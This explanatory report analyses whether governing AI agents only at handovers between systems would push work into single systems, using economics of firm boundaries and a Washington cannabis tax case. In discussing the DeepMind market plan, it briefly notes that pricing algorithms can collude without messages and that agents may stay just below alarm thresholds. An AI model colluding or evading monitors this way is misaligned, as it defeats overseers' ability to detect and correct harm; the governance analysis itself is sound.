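# Does regulating only the transactions between AI systems push work into single systems?

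## The question and the proposals behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools or other agents. Agents have begun to hand work to one another, sometimes between companies, and several groups of researchers want to govern them at these handovers. Their proposals include logging what passes between two systems, charging for it, insuring it, and blocking it when it looks dangerous. But if duties arise only when one AI system deals with another, a developer might avoid them by doing the whole job inside a single system, where outsiders may find the work harder to inspect.

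Nobody appears to have tested whether such rules would push work into single AI systems. Economists have studied a similar problem for decades, in taxes and regulations that treated a sale between two firms differently from the same step inside one firm. The basic reasoning goes back to Ronald Coase's argument that a firm does work itself when buying it on the market costs more. How far this applies to AI depends on how developers put AI systems together and on what exactly the proposals would regulate.

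### Models, systems and what passes between them

A model is a trained network, a very large file of numbers that turns an input into an output. An AI system is one or more models with the software around them, run as a single product or service. A coding assistant that uses a small model to search files and a large one to write code is therefore one system with two models. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as the underlying model plus whatever gives it basic function, such as memory and "scaffolding", the ordinary code that controls when the model runs and what happens to its output.

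A language model produces text, so to act on the world it writes a command that the surrounding software carries out. Engineers call this a tool call. The tool might be a calculator on the same machine or another company's service, such as a weather forecast. The software reaches the outside service through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from others. The difference matters for oversight because the weather company can keep its own record of the request, while only the developer can keep a record of the calculator's use.

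Agents from different companies also need a common format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, standardises how an agent uses a tool. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in April 2025, standardises how one agent delegates work to another, and more than 150 organisations now support it. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), reduces the protocol to four objects. A card gives an agent's identity, its abilities and how to reach it. A task has an identifier, a history and a current state, such as "working" or "completed". Messages carry text or data, and an artifact is whatever the task produced. A2A is designed to hide everything else, including the other agent's model, tools, memory and planning, from the agent that delegates the task. Even a complete record of A2A traffic would therefore show only what agents requested and delivered, not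 how they did the work.

An agent marketplace provides a directory and a means of payment, so that an agent can find another with a skill it lacks and buy the work. A transaction is any handover of work, data or payment between two AI systems that an outsider could record. Transaction-only governance imposes duties (logging, audit, fees, liability) only when one AI system deals with another. Few people propose it in pure form, but large parts of several proposals work that way.

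### A market with rules

The fullest plan for governing interactions is *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Google DeepMind. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task humans routinely perform, could first arise from a network of less capable agents with complementary skills. It calls this "patchwork AGI". Its reasons are mostly economic. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper specialists, and progress comes from better ways of routing jobs among them. Most safety research assumes one powerful model that its developer can test before release, but no developer could test the whole of such a network.

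The proposed remedy is a virtual market, partly separated from the open internet and the real financial system, with rules for every agent that trades in it. Each agent would have an unforgeable cryptographic identifier in a central directory. Before any agent could enter, including one created by another agent, the operators would have to tie its identifier to its owner's verified legal identity. Agents' actions and decisions would be recorded in an append-only log. Each entry would carry a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and the entries would form a chain, so altering an old record would break the links after it. An investigator could then trace a harmful outcome back through a series of agents to the decision that caused it.

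Under the proposals, an agent would have to place a bond in escrow before accepting a high-consequence task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool. An agent that breached trust would also lose reputation, and the operators could revoke its credentials and freeze its deposits. The team also raises the idea of micro-taxes on agent-to-agent interactions. Messages cost almost nothing to send, so agents might flood each other with brute-force haggling or constant polling. The tax would discourage this, much as a "Tobin tax" on financial trades is meant to reduce high-frequency trading.

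Other controls act on the flow of transactions. Circuit breakers, an idea from stock exchanges, would trip if, for example, the rate of transactions between agents suddenly jumped or one group of agents began to hoard resources. The response could range from a rate limit on a few agents to a pause on all non-essential activity. The market would also be divided into sections, so that an agent in the section for running code could call an agent in the section for data access only through a slow, monitored gateway.

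From this, Tomašev and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that a multi-agent system may prove "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. They argue that aligning one large mind means shaping an internal process that nobody can read well. Agents in a network do much of their work through messages to each other, which a regulator can read, delay, charge for or block. Societies also have long experience regulating markets and almost none regulating the inside of a neural network.

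That is a good argument with caveats, some of which the paper includes. Pricing algorithms can learn to collude by watching the market, without exchanging messages, so a message log would not record the collusion. Agents may learn to stay just below the threshold that triggers an alarm. The advantage also depends on work staying spread across systems, a condition that gets less attention in the paper. If the controls made it attractive to move work into one system, they would reduce the visibility they depend on.

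The plan covers individual agents as well as the transactions between them. Each agent would need a reliable way to be interrupted, its own sandbox, alignment training, and certified robustness against hostile inputs, with periodic re-certification. The plan also includes legal liability, insurance and measures against monopoly. These requirements would weaken the incentive to combine work in a single system, because one large agent would have to meet them too. But the standards for individual agents are a condition of entering the market. A system that did all the work itself and sold the results to people might not need to enter, and the standards would then apply to it only if another law required it.

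The authors concede that micro-taxes are "not without risks or downsides" but do not elaborate. Elsewhere, they note that safety checks add cost and delay, so careful agents could lose business to reckless ones, and they want certificates that let careful agents charge more. They also expect the network to stay sparse if agents remain expensive to deploy, which they think would delay the risk of a patchwork AGI. They do not model what happens to the work that a sparse network doesn't do. It could go undone, or one large system could do it all.

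The paper's list of actions that should bear a direct cost includes those that add to systemic risk "by centralising capabilities". If anyone could work out how to measure centralisation, such a charge would offset some of the pressure to move work into single systems. The paper gives no formula for the charge.

### A financial report made by four agents

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a financial analysis of a company. Agent A coordinates the work. Agent B searches for market news and corporate filings, Agent C pulls figures such as revenue and net income out of the filings, and Agent D runs code on those figures to find trends. Agent A then writes the summary. If everything passes through Agent A, the job involves six handovers between agents, because Agent A sends an order to each of the three helpers and receives a delivery from each.

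| Step | What an outside monitor could record with four separate systems | What an outsider could still record if one model does everything |
|---|---|---|
| The customer orders the report | The order and any payment | The same |
| Finding news and filings | A's request to B, the documents B returns, the time, both owners, any payment | Searches and downloads, in the logs of the websites |
| Extracting the figures | The filings C receives and the figures it returns | Nothing |
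| Analysing trends | The figures D receives and the analysis it returns | Nothing, unless the code runs on a rented service |
| Writing the summary | The finished report | The finished report |

Suppose the report overstates revenue. With four systems, an investigator can compare the filing with the number that Agent C returned, and that number with the one Agent D received. These comparisons locate the error without examining any agent's internals, although they don't explain why Agent C got the number wrong. With one model, the investigator has only the filing and the report. The developer may hold detailed logs of the steps between them, perhaps including the model's written reasoning, but outsiders can see those only if the developer shares them or a law requires it.

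The middle column is also an upper limit, because two companies' servers can exchange A2A messages without anyone else seeing them. A monitor gets the record only if the traffic runs through a marketplace or gateway, or if the parties are required to report it.

### Two ways to bring the work inside

If four companies run the four agents, there are two different ways to eliminate the transactions between them. In the first, ownership integration, one company buys the other three, or builds its own versions of their agents, and keeps using four separate models. The handovers still happen, and the company's engineers can log every one, but there are no invoices and no outside business that might complain about a bad delivery. If the company sells the four agents as a single product, they become one AI system, and the handovers stop counting as transactions even though the code hasn't changed.

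In model integration, one model does the searching, reading, calculating and writing, so there are no messages between models for anyone to log, including the developer. If a company instead divided this work among four models it owned, an inspector with legal powers could ask for the messages between them.

Whether work stays in a single system depends partly on how a rule counts systems. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and they ask whether the law should count one agent or seventeen. When copies of one model pass work to each other, the work stays inside one model, but the copies still exchange messages that a developer could keep. They add that what people call a "single" agent today is often a group of instances running on several models.

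The wording of a rule determines which kind of integration it rewards. A tax of one cent on each handover in the financial report comes to six cents when the four agents have four different owners. If the tax applies only between different owners, a company that buys all four agents owes nothing and has no tax reason to merge the models. If it applies to every call between two models, whoever owns them, buying the other companies saves no tax. The owner can avoid the tax only by moving the work into one model, or reduce it by having the agents send fewer, larger messages. The micro-tax that Tomašev and colleagues describe falls on agent-to-agent interactions, which on its face includes those between two agents with the same owner. Their deposits and owner-linked identities matter most when strangers deal with each other.

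Arbel and colleagues' own remedy draws the ownership boundary most sharply. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Every act that an AI performs under the company's digital certificate would legally be the act of the A-corp alone. Handovers between AIs inside the A-corp would have no separate legal existence. Arbel and colleagues argue that because an A-corp holds property, the AIs that control it have an incentive to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, which gives courts a coherent actor on which a penalty will have some effect. That may serve liability well, but it would do little for a regulator who wanted the record of handovers in the financial report, since all six handovers would take place inside the company.

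### Other places to attach the rules

The DeepMind plan belongs to a wider group of proposals. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and shared protocols that sit outside agents and shape their dealings with the world. They compare training an AI model to driver education, and infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras. Their examples include tying an agent to a legal identity, certifying its behaviour, giving agent traffic separate channels, reporting incidents and undoing an agent's actions. These measures target interactions because limiting whom an agent can deal with limits the harm it can do. They present infrastructure as a complement to work on the models themselves.

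Chan and colleagues also note that infrastructure can run inside one organisation as well as between several. A system for reviewing agents' actions could therefore survive ownership integration if the company chose to keep it. They acknowledge that when people run agents on their own computers, no intermediary is there to monitor them, and they hope that whoever deals with those agents will report incidents. This becomes less effective as a system does more of its work internally, because it deals with fewer counterparties who could report a problem.

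Denton proposes payment systems as a narrower control point in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff give their personal views. Payments are easy to count and run through a small number of institutions, which already monitor and block transfers under money-laundering and sanctions law. Denton suggests registering the wallets that agents control, capping what they can spend, flagging unusual activity, and preparing powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations. Governments could loosen the limits later if fears about agents proved overblown.

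This proposal comes closer to transaction-only governance than the others, since almost every control depends on an agent's access to money. In the financial report, four owners who bill each other would generate several payments, while a single owner would generate only the customer's payment. But integration would do little to avoid these controls for the dangers that worry Denton most, because an AI system trying to hire people or rent computers to copy itself still has to pay someone outside, however much of its thinking it does within one model.

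Most discussion of evasion concerns moves from one kind of transaction to another, rather than moves into single systems. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists that August, warn that strict payment rules could drive agents to less regulated financial systems, especially cryptocurrency. Two of the workshop's ideas would still help with work that moves into single systems. An "agent bill of materials" would list the models an agent runs on, so a customer or regulator could at least learn whether a product contains four models or one. AI companies would use "model deployment cards" to report regularly on how their models behave after release, including in internal deployment, a developer's use of its own AI inside the company. Both ideas would apply even when no two systems interact, though they would begin as voluntary practice.

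Registration also applies to agents or models rather than to individual deals. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a register with three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration makes it a recognised legal object and offers legal protections as an incentive for owners to register. Full registration requires a surety bond and a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes. Merging the four reporting agents would reduce four registrations to one, but the duty to register would remain. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) discusses registers for frontier models as well as for agents. A register of models would still apply if a developer moved all the work into one model.

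All of this is at an early stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but describes practice around multi-agent systems as still a matter of research.

Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, expects companies to supply most of this infrastructure unprompted, because customers want agents they can control and agents that can deal with other agents. He sees weaker private incentives, and so a stronger case for government, in monitoring for system-wide failures and in circuit breakers. An identity system that strangers trust moves work into the market by making it easier to hire a stranger's agent, and economists such as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to lower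 the cost of checking identities and enforcing contracts in general. Duties push work into single systems only when they cost the two parties more than they get back, and if Chan is right about incentives, governments would have to impose most of those duties.

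## Why a rule on transactions could change what is done inside one system

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) addressed a gap in the economics of his day by asking why firms have managers at all if prices can direct production. Economists said that when a material becomes worth more in one use than in another, its price in that use rises and more of it goes there. Inside a firm, however, a worker changes departments because a manager tells him to.

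His answer was that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out the going prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A long contract saves some of this effort, but the buyer can't know exactly what he will need years ahead, so the contract has to leave the details open. In an employment contract, for example, a worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits in return for a wage, so the employer doesn't have to negotiate a new contract for each task.

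Managing has its own costs. Coase expected these to rise as a firm takes on more, because the manager makes more mistakes and puts people and equipment to worse use. A firm therefore tends to grow until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market or in another firm.

A sales tax changes the point at which a firm buys something instead of making it, because the tax raises the cost of buying from another firm but doesn't apply to work done within one firm. Coase made the same argument about quotas and price controls that exempt what a firm produces for its own use. He doubted that such measures had created firms, since firms had other reasons to exist, and he expected a sales tax only to make them larger. Similarly, large AI systems already exist for reasons unrelated to logging duties or fees, and the question is whether such duties would lead developers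 to give those systems more of the work.

Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, describes how many American firms got around price controls and rationing during and just after the Second World War through vertical integration, in which one firm carries out successive stages of production that separate firms could do. A cabinet maker couldn't legally charge what a radio manufacturer would have paid for extra cabinets, so nobody made them. A radio manufacturer that owned the cabinet shop could get the cabinets without buying them, so the price limit didn't apply. Private controls had similar results. Steel companies, chemical firms and even the cities of Cologne and Frankfurt acquired mines when a German cartel raised the price of coal. These are examples rather than a count, so they show that some firms respond this way but not how large a burden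 it takes.

### The ordinary reasons to make or buy

Taxes and controls are a side issue in most research on vertical integration. Lafontaine and Slade (2007), in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, reviewed the evidence on the more usual motives. The best studied is protecting an investment that is valuable to only one partner. Suppose a supplier builds a machine that makes parts for a single customer. The customer can then demand a lower price, because the machine is worth little to anyone else. The supplier, as the only one with the machine, can threaten to stop deliveries. A complete contract would prevent this, but real contracts leave gaps. An AI developer that rebuilds its product around another company's agent takes a similar risk.

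The surveyed studies mostly agree with the theory. Manufacturers more often make a part themselves when it is complex, when it needs specialised equipment or training, or when demand or design is uncertain. Chains of shops and restaurants own more of their outlets when the brand is worth more, and fewer when local effort matters more, since an independent owner who keeps the profit has a reason to work hard. Williamson (1971), in *The Vertical Integration of Production*, adds that a manager can settle a dispute between two departments by giving an order, while two firms have to haggle or go to court.

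Lafontaine and Slade call the weight of this evidence "overwhelming". Bresnahan and Levin (2012), in *Vertical Integration and Market Structure*, are more doubtful. Most studies correlate integration with rough proxies for the difficulty of contracting, and very few directly measure what it costs to deal with another firm. So even if the direction is right, it is hard to say how much any of these motives matters. Firms also have options between a one-off purchase and a merger, such as long contracts, joint ventures and part ownership. Some power stations built beside a coal mine own the mine and others sign long contracts with it, and there is little evidence that the owners do better. A company that wants to escape a rule on AI transactions might likewise sign a long contract instead of merging, if most of the rule's burden falls on making a new deal (checking an identity, say) and little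 falls on each message.

AI could change the ordinary costs of both trading between firms and organising work within them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that several limits on firms' growth come from people, who pass on information slowly and mostly prefer not to work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and designers can in principle build them not to shirk. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms that each operate in many industries.

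But Hadfield and Koh also expect agents to make markets work more smoothly by researching products and checking prices. Coase's argument depends on the difference between the cost of using the market and the cost of organizing work inside a firm, and nobody knows yet which will fall further. If both become very small, the difference may become small too, and a modest fee could then determine whether work is done inside one system, even in cases where it would never have changed what human firms did.

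### When a rule tips the decision

Coase gives a condition for one firm to take over another's work. Firm A should absorb firm B only if A's cost of organising B's work exceeds B's own cost by no more than the cost of a market exchange. Fleischer (2012), in *Tax and the Boundaries of the Firm*, applies the same reasoning to tax: a firm grows at the margin so long as the added cost of keeping the activity inside is less than the tax saved. For a rule on AI transactions, the condition also needs a term for whatever good the rule does the parties. A developer moves work inside when

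**E < B − R**

E is the extra cost, before the rule, of having one system do the whole job instead of buying part of it from a supplier. The cost of buying includes the supplier's price and the cost of finding the supplier, checking the work and arguing about mistakes. If E is negative, the developer had a reason to do the work inside even without the rule.

B is the burden that the rule puts on an outside deal but not on work done inside one system. It includes fees, staff time, delay, expected liability and the exposure of any commercial secrets that a log would reveal. It excludes duties that apply either way, such as a safety test for every agent. The burden can be smaller than it looks. If a supplier has to leave a $10,000 deposit in escrow for a month and could have earned 6% a year on it, the deposit costs the supplier $50 in lost earnings, plus the risk of losing the deposit. It matters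 little which party formally pays a fee, because a supplier that pays it will try to recover it in its price.

R is the two parties' combined benefit from having a transaction recorded. It excludes any benefit they could get as cheaply by keeping the work inside one system. For example, a customer may pay more for a report with a traceable history, or a supplier may find it easier to prove that it delivered what it promised.

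Suppose B is five cents a job and R is two cents. Jobs that cost up to three cents more to do inside will then move there. Jobs that were already cheaper inside will stay there, and a job that costs ten cents more inside will stay outside. The size of the shift depends on how many jobs fall within those three cents. For human firms, economists can estimate this from measured elasticities (the percentage change in one quantity for a one percent change in another). If R is larger than B, some jobs that were slightly cheaper inside will move out instead.

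### A 4% tax on four stages

Consider a product that takes four stages of work, each of which adds $25 of value. The government charges a turnover tax of 4%, meaning a tax on the full price of every sale with no deduction for tax already paid on inputs. If four firms form a chain, the first sells its work for $25 plus tax, or $26. The second adds $25 and pays tax on the whole $51, so it charges $53.04. The third charges $81.16 and the fourth $110.41. The tax on the first firm's work has by then been through three more rounds of tax:

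25 × (1.04 + 1.04² + 1.04³ + 1.04⁴) = 110.41

This build-up is called tax cascading. A single firm that does all four stages makes one sale and charges $104. It can undercut the chain as long as its costs before tax are less than about 6.2% higher, because $106.16 plus 4% tax equals the chain's price of $110.41.

The four agents that produce the financial report are arranged differently. Agent A buys from the other three and sells the result, so each supplier's work is taxed when A buys it and again in the final sale. If each agent's work is worth $25, A pays $78 for its inputs, adds $25 and charges $107.12. Here, a single system would lose its advantage if its costs were only 3% higher.

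| Who does the four stages | Price with a 4% turnover tax | Price with a 4% value-added tax | How much higher a single firm's costs could be under the turnover tax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four firms in a chain | $110.41 | $104 | 6.2% |
| One coordinator and three suppliers | $107.12 | $104 | 3.0% |
| One firm | $104 | $104 | – |

A value-added tax (VAT) removes the difference by crediting each buyer for the tax paid on its inputs. In the chain, the second firm charges $2 of tax on a $50 sale, subtracts the $1 it paid to the first firm, and sends the government $1. Each of the four firms sends $1, for a total of $4, the same amount a single firm would owe.

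With one coordinator, the single firm's advantage equals the tax rate times the share of the work that the coordinator buys in, here 4% of three quarters, or 3%. It can never exceed 4%, however many suppliers there are. In a chain, where each firm sells to the next, the advantage grows with the number of firms. Ten firms that each add $10 would have to charge $124.86, and a single firm could charge less even if its costs were 20% higher. A tax like this would therefore be much harder on a chain of agents that each delegate to the next than on one agent that delegates directly to several helpers.

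Firms can save tax without all merging into one, and the incentive to merge is strongest close to the customer. In the four-firm chain, the final price falls by $1.12 if only the first two firms merge and by $3.25 if only the last two do, because the price of the last sale between firms includes the value added at every earlier stage.

These figures assume that firms pass the whole tax on to their customers and that customers don't care how many firms took part. If customers would pay $6.41 more for a product with a record at every stage, the single firm would lose its advantage over the chain. A premium of $3.12 would be enough to remove its advantage over the coordinator.

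### A fee for every call

Logging duties and micro-taxes may work less like a proportional tax than like a fixed fee for each call, which stays the same however much the work is worth. At one cent per handover, ordering and receiving a $25 analysis adds two cents in fees, less than a tenth of one percent of the price. If Agent C charges a tenth of a cent to pull one figure out of a filing, the same two cents is twenty times the price of the work. It would be cheaper for Agent A to find the figure itself, even if using its own model cost twenty times what Agent C charges.

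Agent A could also send fewer, larger calls. Asking for 200 figures one at a time takes 200 requests and 200 deliveries, which cost $4 in fees, while asking for all 200 at once costs two cents. A proportional tax would collect the same amount either way if the price of the work stayed the same.

Some of this is intended, since Tomašev and colleagues propose the micro-tax to discourage agents from flooding each other with messages. One message can still contain all 200 figures, but a monitor that could have stopped the work after the third suspicious request can now intervene only at the start or the end. The fee also gives the coordinator a reason to hand over a whole job ("analyse this company") instead of a series of steps. The log then contains the instruction and the finished product, with very little in between.

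A fixed yearly cost discourages developers from using outside agents at all, especially small developers with few jobs to spread it over. But once a developer has paid to register its agent and connect it to a logging service, each further transaction adds little or nothing to the cost, so the developer has no reason to use outside agents less.

### Changing the label instead of the work

All this assumes that a developer has to move the work to escape the duty. Fleischer argues that when tax law favours larger firms, firms often expand their legal boundaries and leave the underlying business mostly as it was. He imagines Apple buying phones from an independent Chinese manufacturer. To save tax, Apple could open its own factory in China, which would change what the firm actually does. Or it could leave production as it is and set up a subsidiary in Singapore that buys the phones from the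 same manufacturer and resells them to the rest of Apple at a higher price, so that more of the profit arises in Singapore. He expects firms to change production mainly when they can't find an arrangement like the second one.

An AI company could do something similar by licensing its suppliers' models and running them on its own servers as parts of one product. The regulator would lose its record of the handovers, even though the same models would be doing the same work. If the rule doesn't cover what happens inside a product, this may be a far cheaper way to avoid it than training one model to do everything.

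*Tax and the Boundaries of the Firm* (Barry and Fleischer, 2024) extends the argument to income taxes. These measure income mainly through market deals, and a company that deals with itself has more room to choose where and when its profit appears, which favours making things in-house over buying them. Other parts of the tax code, such as breaks for small businesses, favour splitting companies up. Barry and Fleischer warn against assuming that the two kinds of rule cancel out, because the rules usually affect different decisions. Rules on AI might not cancel out either. A strict duty on large models combined with a fee on deals between companies could produce one company that owns a great many small models.

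### What a record is worth

The strength of the push inward also depends on R, and there are good reasons to think R is sometimes large. Williamson discusses a businessman who knows he can fulfil a long contract but can't convince anyone else, so he has to do the work himself. Williamson compares him to a healthy person who goes without insurance because he can't easily prove his health to an insurer. A certificate or a reliable history of past jobs would let the businessman trade. It could also let a careful AI supplier charge more than a careless one. Williamson expects more vertical integration where people trust each other less, so on his account a rule that raised trust between strangers' agents would reduce integration.

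Records could help in court as well. One of his reasons for integration is that an outsider often can't establish what happened between two firms without great expense. A log that neither party can alter reduces that expense. It could protect a supplier that delivered correct figures to a coordinator that later misused them, though it would hurt the supplier if the figures were wrong. A developer that does all the work inside one system can keep logs too, but a judge has more reason to trust a record held by a third party.

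Hadfield and Koh think AI agents will need something like company registration. An American firm can't sue or be sued in a state's courts until it has registered there, and others would hesitate to sign contracts with an unregistered firm. Hadfield and Koh are less sure how long agents' records should last. A permanent record lets agents avoid those that have cheated, but it may also send all the business to a few agents with long, favourable histories, when newer ones might be just as good.

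A rule requiring records probably adds burden and no benefit when two companies can set up a log between themselves, because they can keep one voluntarily if it is worth more than it costs. The rule is more likely to help with a register or a common format, whose value to each company depends on how many others use it. R should therefore count only what the rule adds to the records that companies would have kept anyway.

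It also matters what a record contains. Lafontaine and Slade analyse a manufacturer that can't see how hard a retailer works but has two imperfect guides, the retailer's sales and direct checks such as store inspections. In their model, the best share of the retailer's pay to tie to sales is

a = 1 / (1 + r × s + s / d)

Here r is the retailer's dislike of risk, s is the noise in sales as a measure of effort, and d is the noise in the direct checks. A high share means the retailer bears the gains and losses, like an independent business, while a low share resembles a salary inside an integrated firm. If r, s and d all equal 1, the share is one third. Halving the noise in sales raises it to one half, which favours buying from an independent firm. Halving the noise in the direct checks instead lowers it from one third to one quarter, which favours integration.

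The evidence fits both parts of this result. Makers of electronic components relied more on their own sales staff when individual results were hard to measure. Franchise chains tended to own fewer outlets where distance made inspections expensive. In trucking, George Baker and Thomas Hubbard found that on-board computers, which let a company see how its drivers drove, led to more integration.

A log of agents' orders and deliveries mostly makes results easier to observe, so by this reasoning it should make buying from outside more attractive. Better tools for watching what a company's own agents do at each step should make it less attractive. The model applies imperfectly to AI because it concerns people who find effort unpleasant and worry about their income. The nearest equivalent in AI is the company behind the supplying agent, which decides how much computing to use on a job that the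 buyer can't see it doing.

### Cheaper specialists and other taxes

Even a burden on transactions that brings no benefit may change little if specialists are much cheaper. Stigler criticized people who believe that deals between firms are expensive and those within firms are free. He pointed to the gun trade in Birmingham, where about 5,800 people made guns in 1861, most of them in a small district around one church. The typical master gun-maker had only a warehouse. He bought barrels, locks and triggers from separate makers, then sent the parts to a long series of specialists who each did one step of the assembly or finishing. A 4% turnover tax would have been a severe burden on a trade like this, but without one it could compete with any gun trade in the world.

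Stigler thought that firms in young industries do most things themselves because no suppliers exist yet, and that specialists take over stages of production as the market grows large enough to support them. The available data fit this view, though he didn't consider them conclusive. Among American manufacturers with several plants, the share in which one plant supplied another fell from 13% in 1919 to 10% in 1937. If AI follows the same course, a burden on transactions would raise the amount of business a specialist needs to survive, and some specialists would never start. This might happen without any visible merger, and a regulator looking for work moving into large systems would miss it because the work would have been there all along.

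Specialisation has an advantage in research too. Bresnahan and Levin note that when several independent inventors try different approaches, a buyer can wait and choose the one that worked. A developer that commits to doing everything in one model gives up that choice, and the loss belongs in E.

A tax on production can even keep firms from integrating. Moriconi (2016), in *Taxation, Industry Integration and Production Efficiency*, models firms made up of two units whose managers prefer different ways of working. Integration forces the units to coordinate, which raises output, but the managers dislike adapting. If coordination adds $6 of sales and the managers would need $5 to accept it, they integrate. A 20% tax on sales cuts the gain to $4.80, so they stay separate. A lump-sum tax, which takes the same amount whatever the firm does, doesn't affect the choice.

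Across 21 rich countries between 1970 and 2005, he also found that taxes on production rose most where manufacturing became less integrated. An increase in those taxes of about four percentage points went with a fall of about 1.6 points in the share of value that manufacturers produced in-house. This is a correlation, and his measure combines VAT with sales taxes, excise duties and others, so it is weak evidence about a tax that firms can avoid by merging. Still, it suggests that some taxes may discourage integration. A tax on every finished job, however many systems did it, wouldn't reward anyone for moving work inside one system, and it might make integration less attractive by reducing the financial gains from better coordination. Liability can also give a company a reason to split up, if a smaller company has less to lose in court.

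### Which work can move inside

Some transactions can't be replaced by work inside one system. An AI system can learn to read filings, do calculations and write summaries, and its developer can buy the computers to run the code. But however capable the system becomes, it can't sell itself shares that someone else owns, make a bank accept a payment, or read a newspaper's unpublished archive without the newspaper's permission. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may need to work only through approved protocols or platforms. A developer couldn't avoid such a requirement for these actions by building a larger model, because the bank or broker would still be a separate party.

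Some things fall between the two, because a developer can bring them inside the system at a price. It can license a database and keep a copy, which replaces thousands of small recorded requests with one large purchase, although it will have to pay again when the data go out of date. It can also store old web pages, but these won't include the latest news.

Coase noticed that taking over part of a supplier's work often just moves the transaction. If firm B carries out several stages and firm A absorbs only the last one, A still has to buy from B, but it buys a different product. In the financial report example, if Agent A learns to extract figures, it no longer needs Agent C, but it still needs the filings that Agent B collects. If it also learns to collect the filings, it still has to request them from the websites that publish them.

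## What happened when turnover taxes were removed

Theory alone doesn't show how much work a burden on transactions would lead firms to do in-house. Economists have estimated this from cases in which a government abolished a turnover tax, so that firms could buy tax-free the inputs they had been making themselves. The most detailed case is the legal cannabis trade in Washington State.

### Cannabis in Washington State

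Washington's first legal cannabis shops opened in July 2014. The state licenses cultivators, who grow the plants; manufacturers, who dry, cure and package the flowers; and retailers. One firm may be both a cultivator and a manufacturer, but a retailer may not own a stake in either. For the first year, every firm paid a 25% tax on its sales. A manufacturer that grew its own plants avoided one round of this tax, because moving plants from the grow room to the drying room wasn't a sale. On 1 July 2015 the state abolished the tax on cultivators and manufacturers and raised the tax on retail sales to 37%, aiming to collect about the same revenue.

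*Vertical Integration and Production Inefficiency in the Presence of a Gross Receipts Tax* (Hansen, Miller and Weber, 2021) used this change to estimate how much integration the tax had caused. Firms had almost no time to prepare for the change. "You have a few hours to change an entire market's pricing structure," one shop manager complained. The state senate had let the bill lapse twice that year before passing it on 27 June, and the governor signed it on 30 June, the day before it took effect.

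Washington also keeps unusually complete "seed-to-sale" records. Firms register every plant when they plant it. They group the harvested flowers into numbered lots, and the numbers link each later lot, down to the packets on a shop's shelf, to the firms that grew and manufactured it. Inspectors visit growers and manufacturers about four times a year on average. Cannabis cannot legally cross the state line, so the records cover the whole legal supply chain.

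Hansen and colleagues counted a lot as integrated if the same firm had grown and manufactured it. Most of the other lots came from firms that both grew and manufactured but had bought some plants from other firms or sold some to them. The measure therefore captures a choice that firms made lot by lot, much as an AI developer might decide job by job whether to call another company's agent.

The state taxed only sales between firms, but it also kept records on the plants inside each firm. Firms that integrated saved money, but their work still appeared in those records, so economists could measure the response. A rule that logged only transactions between AI systems would leave no such record of work that moved inside a single system.

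Hansen and colleagues used an interrupted time series to isolate the reform's effect. They fitted one trend to the weekly data from before the reform and another to the data from after it, then measured the jump between the two. They left out the first six weeks after the reform because manufacturers take about six weeks to turn harvested plants into packets, so the packets they sold in that period contained plants acquired under the old tax.

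This method has no comparison group, because the only other state with a similar market, Colorado, required shops to grow most of what they sold. The estimate is therefore reliable only if nothing else changed the integrated share at the same time as the tax change. The market was only a year old, so other things may have been changing too. Hansen and colleagues repeated the calculation for the same weeks a year later, when the tax did not change, and found almost no jump. Excluding firms that inspectors had caught misreporting made little difference to the original estimate.

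Before the reform, about 94% of the cannabis that manufacturers sold to shops was integrated. That share then fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 4.9% of its starting level. Under the tax, a grower who sold to a manufacturer kept 75 cents of each dollar. After the reform, the grower kept the whole dollar, an increase of 33.3%. Dividing the 4.9% fall by the 33.3% increase gives an elasticity of −0.15.

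That number understates the effect on trade between firms. The share of cannabis that one firm grew and another manufactured rose from about 6% to nearly 11%, an increase of roughly three quarters. A tax with an equal and opposite effect would eliminate more than two fifths of the trade between firms while barely changing the share of work done inside them. For a regulator whose records cover only transactions, the loss of trade is more relevant.

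Even so, the tax did not cause most of the integration. A year after the reform, firms that had never faced the tax still grew more than 85% of what they sold.

### Old firms and new firms

Growing and drying cannabis require different rooms and equipment, and converting a room from one use to the other is expensive. Some growers said that they hadn't wanted to invest in manufacturing but couldn't afford to sell their plants under the tax. Once they had paid for drying rooms, it often made sense to keep using them even after the tax was abolished. A new firm could avoid that expense. In the previous section's condition, E, the extra cost of doing the work inside, therefore includes the price of a drying room for a new firm but not for one that already has it.

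Hansen and colleagues compared firms that entered after the reform with firms that entered before it, at the same age, because cannabis firms tend to use more of their own plants when they first open. The newcomers' integrated share was 7.5 points lower. Adding this to the immediate fall of 4.6 points gives a long-run fall of 12.1 points and an elasticity of −0.39. Newcomers were also more than twice as likely to buy all their plants from others. By contrast, among firms that entered before the reform, later entrants were about as integrated as earlier ones.

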